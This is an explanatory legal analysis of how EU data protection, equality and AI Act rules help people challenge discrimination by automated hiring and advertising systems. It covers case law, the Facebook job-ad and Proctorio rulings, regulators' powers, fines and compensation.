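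*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) clarified what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how much different data would have changed the result might be. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

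The retailer might therefore have to tell the applicant that she scored 58, that the cut-off was 66, and that she would have scored 69 without the gap. It could object that its decision was not automated, because recruiters may add CVs by hand, but that objection is weak here, since nobody opened her CV. The Austrian employment service succeeded with a similar argument in 2025, but its advisers interviewed every jobseeker.

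The retailer normally has one month to answer a GDPR request and may take two more if the request is complex. In *Bulicke* (2010), the Court accepted a German rule that gave rejected applicants two months to claim compensation, provided the period did not start before they knew of the alleged discrimination. Where such a short limit applies, the applicant would be wise to send her claim to the retailer before the data arrive and to ask it to preserve the logs, which it may otherwise delete after six months.

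She can also complain to the market surveillance authority. Under Article 85, the authority must take complaints into account in its work, but it need not investigate hers or give her a decision. A data protection authority has stricter duties. If it does not handle her complaint, or fails to tell her about its progress or outcome within three months, she can take the authority to court.

### How the burden of proof shifts

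Through these rights, the applicant may learn that the gap kept her from getting an interview, but not how many women over 50 reached the top 200. She would need that number to compare them with other groups. Equality law partly makes up for this through a two-step rule on proof. The claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate, which in an indirect discrimination case can mean proving that its practice was justified.

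The rule goes back to *Danfoss* (1989). A Danish company paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, but added supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. Men earned 6.85% more than women on average, and the workers could not tell which supplements caused the difference. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

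A ranking model is similarly opaque, and *Danfoss* suggests that the employer should bear the consequences. But the Danish workers' union had figures on what men and women earned, whereas a rejected applicant seldom has any figures about the other applicants.

Sometimes an employer's own public statements are evidence of discrimination. In *Feryn* (2008), a director of a Belgian firm that fitted garage doors said publicly that it would not hire "immigrants" because customers did not want them in their homes. The Court held that such statements were enough for a presumption of discrimination, and that the firm had to prove that its actual recruitment was different. When software discriminates, there is no such statement to use as evidence, and the retailer may not know that its tool disadvantages anyone.

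Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer in Germany, applied twice for a job whose requirements she met and was rejected both times without an interview. The employer gave her no information, not even whether it had hired someone else. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, but that an employer's refusal to grant any access to information could help to establish a presumption of discrimination. The German Federal Labour Court nevertheless dismissed her claim in 2013.

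Article 86 could make this inference harder to draw. A retailer that sends a short, uninformative explanation has not refused all access, so a court may be less willing to count its silence about the other applicants as evidence of discrimination. The applicant would do better to combine the explanation with general statistics. If the retailer admits that career gaps lower the score, and official figures show that women take more time out to care for relatives, a court could presume indirect discrimination without seeing the model.

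She can also ask a court to order the retailer to disclose its selection rates. The retailer cannot refuse simply because the records concern other people. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR requires judges to weigh those people's privacy against the parties' need for evidence, and to consider safeguards such as pseudonymisation. If the figures showed that the tool shortlisted 10% of women over 50 and 30% of men of the same age, the burden of proof would very probably shift to the retailer. It would then have to justify a ranking that it could not explain because the model is opaque.

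### Facebook's job adverts

Outsiders can sometimes establish a presumption of discrimination by testing a system themselves. The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's system for delivering adverts. According to its report, *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), it specified only that its job adverts should be shown to adults who lived in, or had recently been in, a particular country, and it used a setting that shows adverts to the people most likely to click on them.

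The adverts were for real vacancies from the job site Indeed, had neutral wording and pictures, and ran for about a week. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, described this method in an interview for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. The table combines figures from Napolitano and the British news site Ekklesia, converted where necessary into the share of women.

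| Country | Job advertised | Women among those who saw the advert |
|---|---|---|
| France | Preschool teacher | 93% |
| France | Psychologist | 88% |
| France | Pilot | 25% |
| France | Mechanic | 6% |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% |
| Netherlands | Chef | 21% |

A surplus of women or men among Facebook's users cannot explain these results, because it would skew all the adverts in a country towards the same sex. The tests could not show how the algorithm produced the difference, but a claimant does not have to show this at the first step.

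In June 2023, Global Witness and women's organisations complained to the equality bodies of both countries. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided the Dutch case on 18 February 2025. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, reports in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in* that the Institute treated displaying job adverts as a service under Dutch equality law and accepted that the tests established a presumption of indirect sex discrimination. Facebook's owner, Meta, then had to rebut the presumption and failed.

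According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the Institute reasoned that the algorithm can reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it, because it learns from what users click on. Meta had acknowledged that gender could be one of the data points, and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. In the Institute's view, Meta had a duty to look for and neutralise such effects, and had not shown that it did so.

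The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*) and classed this as indirect discrimination. If Facebook used gender itself to decide who saw an advert, a court might instead find direct discrimination, which is harder to defend.

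In its defence, Meta said that it did not allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender, but Global Witness had not targeted its adverts by gender and the audiences were still lopsided. In the Dutch case, Meta also disputed the country's jurisdiction. Napolitano reports that Meta argued before the French body that its algorithms seek the people most interested in an advert, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one.

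The comparison is partly fair, because an advertiser has good reason to look for interested readers. But anyone can buy a sports magazine and see all its adverts, whereas if Facebook does not show a woman an advert for a mechanic's job, she cannot know that she missed it. The algorithm also infers her interest partly from other people's behaviour, so she may miss the advert even if she is a trained mechanic.

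The tests were less successful on age. Bannor said that the adverts reached some age groups more than others, but the Institute found no age discrimination. Outside tests work best when the disparity is as extreme as it was between men and women in this case, and when testers can see who received what. Testers could see this on Facebook because it gives advertisers a breakdown of their audience, but a retailer doesn't give job applicants a breakdown of its shortlist.

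Neither body could fine Meta. The Dutch decision is not legally binding, but a court would have to consider its findings if the dispute went further, according to Dotto in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The French body gave Meta three months to report what it would do. Meta replied that it disagreed and was assessing its options, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

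### The Dutch exam-proctoring case

In another dispute before the Dutch Institute, the defendant rebutted the presumption. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at VU Amsterdam, took exams at home during the Covid-19 pandemic. The university used Proctorio, software that monitors students through their webcams to detect cheating. Pocornie said the program had trouble detecting her face and she had to sit exams with a lamp shining on it.

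In December 2022 the Institute held that she had established a presumption of racial discrimination. She relied on her own experience and on research in which face-detection software worked less well on darker skin, and did not have to explain how Proctorio worked. The university had not yet disproved discrimination, so the Institute gave it ten weeks to provide more evidence.

The university then submitted data from the software about her exams. In October 2023 the Institute concluded from the data that her skin colour had not caused the problems, so the university had not discriminated against her by using the software. But the university had discriminated by failing to handle her complaint carefully enough. The finding on the software concerned one student's exams, so it does not establish that Proctorio works equally well for everyone.

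The same two-step rule led to opposite results because the university provided relevant data and Meta did not. Detailed logs could therefore be the invented retailer's best defence against an unfounded claim. Like the university, the retailer uses another company's software, which is another reason to secure access to the logs in the contract.

Both disputes began with someone willing to investigate or complain. In a few cases, the company itself raises the concern. The dating app Breeze, for example, suspected that its matching algorithm disadvantaged dark-skinned users, according to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025).

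### What authorities can demand

Market surveillance authorities can obtain evidence that a rejected applicant cannot. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, they can demand a system's technical documentation and its training, validation and test data. They can also inspect the source code if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. If they find that a system breaches the Act, they can order the provider to correct the system or take it off the market.

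Equality bodies depend partly on market surveillance authorities. The original Article 77 let equality bodies request the documentation required by the Act directly from companies. Under the amended article, they send these requests to the market surveillance authority, which must provide access without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer. The European Parliament and Council presented this as a way to strengthen cooperation. The change may spare companies duplicate requests, but an understaffed authority can now delay a discrimination inquiry.

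The change does not affect any power an equality body has under other laws to question companies directly. If the documents are not enough to establish a breach, the body can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. In the applicant's case, the test could compare the scores of equally qualified men and women over 50, which would be more useful than a summary of tests the software firm designed itself.

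Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500 set minimum standards for equality bodies. Member states had to implement them by 19 June 2026. The directives require these bodies to be independent and adequately resourced, and give them power to investigate and to take part in court proceedings. Member states can still choose whether an equality body issues binding decisions or only opinions, and whether it may sue in its own name, so the applicant's chances may depend on where she lives.

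The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive competence under the AI Act to supervise AI systems that form part of a very large online platform, such as Facebook. Its powers extend to employers only if they belong to the same group as the provider, so a shop that advertises on Facebook stays under national supervision. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. The AI Office can enter business premises, seal records and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

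It is less clear whether victims could use what the AI Office finds. Under Article 75a(8), information the Office collects under its new powers can be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, whereas Article 77 is meant to help equality bodies enforce other laws. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches, so claimants could at least rely on the published findings.

### Fines, and who will impose them

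| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited AI practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Providers' duties on high-risk systems, including those on bias, and deployers' duties under Article 26 | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. If the invented software firm has a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine for failing to examine its data for bias is €600,000. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for ignoring the instructions. The Omnibus extended the lower ceiling in the second and third rows to small mid-caps. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million, the maximum fine for breaching the duties on bias fell from €15 million to €3.6 million.

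The list of breaches in Article 99(4) omits two duties that matter to victims, so a bank that skips its fundamental rights impact assessment, or a retailer that refuses an explanation under Article 86, faces only whatever penalty national law provides. The AI Office, by contrast, can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a benefits office may face no financial penalty.

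Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Many were late, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Some supervision was under way by November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that governments shared their experience of market surveillance at a meeting of the AI Board, which brings together the member states, but it gives no figures for designated authorities or their staff.

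Designating an authority does not ensure that it can deal with discrimination. The Act requires authorities to have staff with expertise in AI, data protection and fundamental rights, and member states must report every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and staff. Inspectors need to know when a gap between men and women requires justification, as well as how to read a model's documentation.

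### Compliance with the AI Act is not a defence

The retailer could lose a discrimination case even if the software firm met every requirement of the Act and the retailer followed every instruction. Under Recital 63, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other laws. Article 82 also lets authorities order corrections to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights.

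The applicant has lost the same opportunity whether or not the retailer was careful, although the retailer might find liability unfair because it did what the AI Act required and could not inspect the model. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court held that member states may not make compensation for sex discrimination in recruitment depend on fault. Accepting compliance as a defence would also let a technical standard, written largely by private experts, narrow the protection of the equality directives.

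An employer is usually responsible for discrimination caused by software it buys. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights warns employers in *Recruiter of computer?* that they are responsible if a recruitment algorithm discriminates. Whether the employer can recover its losses from the software supplier depends mainly on their contract.

Compliance can still matter as evidence. Good test results may help the retailer rebut a presumption of discrimination, and a record of rejected alternatives may help it show that a criterion was necessary. Missing records could count against it, but the Act does not reverse the burden of proof when a company breaches its duties. Under the pay transparency directive, by contrast, an employer that fails to meet its transparency obligations must generally prove that it did not discriminate in pay. A similar rule for high-risk AI would have given companies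 a stronger reason to test for bias.

### Compensation

AI Act fines go to public budgets, not to the people a system harmed. The applicant's main claim is therefore under national equality law, which must provide effective, proportionate and dissuasive sanctions. In *Von Colson* (1984), the Court of Justice rejected German rules under which a woman who was denied a job because of her sex could recover little more than her travel costs.

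*Draehmpaehl* allowed compensation to be capped at three months' salary if the employer proves that the applicant would not have got the job even without discrimination. At a salary of €2,800 a month, the cap would be €8,400. Without that proof, the cap does not apply and the applicant's claim could be much larger. But the retailer invited few of the people it shortlisted, so it might well be able to show that it would have chosen someone else.

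The retailer might offer to pay without admitting discrimination. An airline did this in *Braathens* (2021), after a passenger complained that it had singled him out for a security check because of his ethnicity. The Court held that he was still entitled to have a court examine whether discrimination had occurred. Where software is involved, a finding of discrimination may also help other people whom the same system rejected.

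The applicant may also claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR if the retailer processed her data unlawfully, for example by making a prohibited automated decision. Distress can count as damage, and the Court held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that it need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. But she must prove the damage, since a breach of the GDPR alone is not enough.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused a harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Equality law already shifts the burden of proof for victims of discrimination at work, so they lose less from the withdrawal than people who want to sue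 the software firm or whose complaints, such as age bias in a mortgage score, fall outside the equality directives.

The new Product Liability Directive does not fill this gap. It covers software sold from 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, property damage and loss of data. Its recitals state that discrimination alone does not give rise to liability.

Joint action could make small claims worthwhile. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to enforce the AI Act through representative actions, which can include claims for compensation. Rejected borrowers could benefit once the high-risk duties apply. Job applicants probably do not count as consumers, so they would have to sue alone unless national law lets a trade union, equality body or other organisation act for them.
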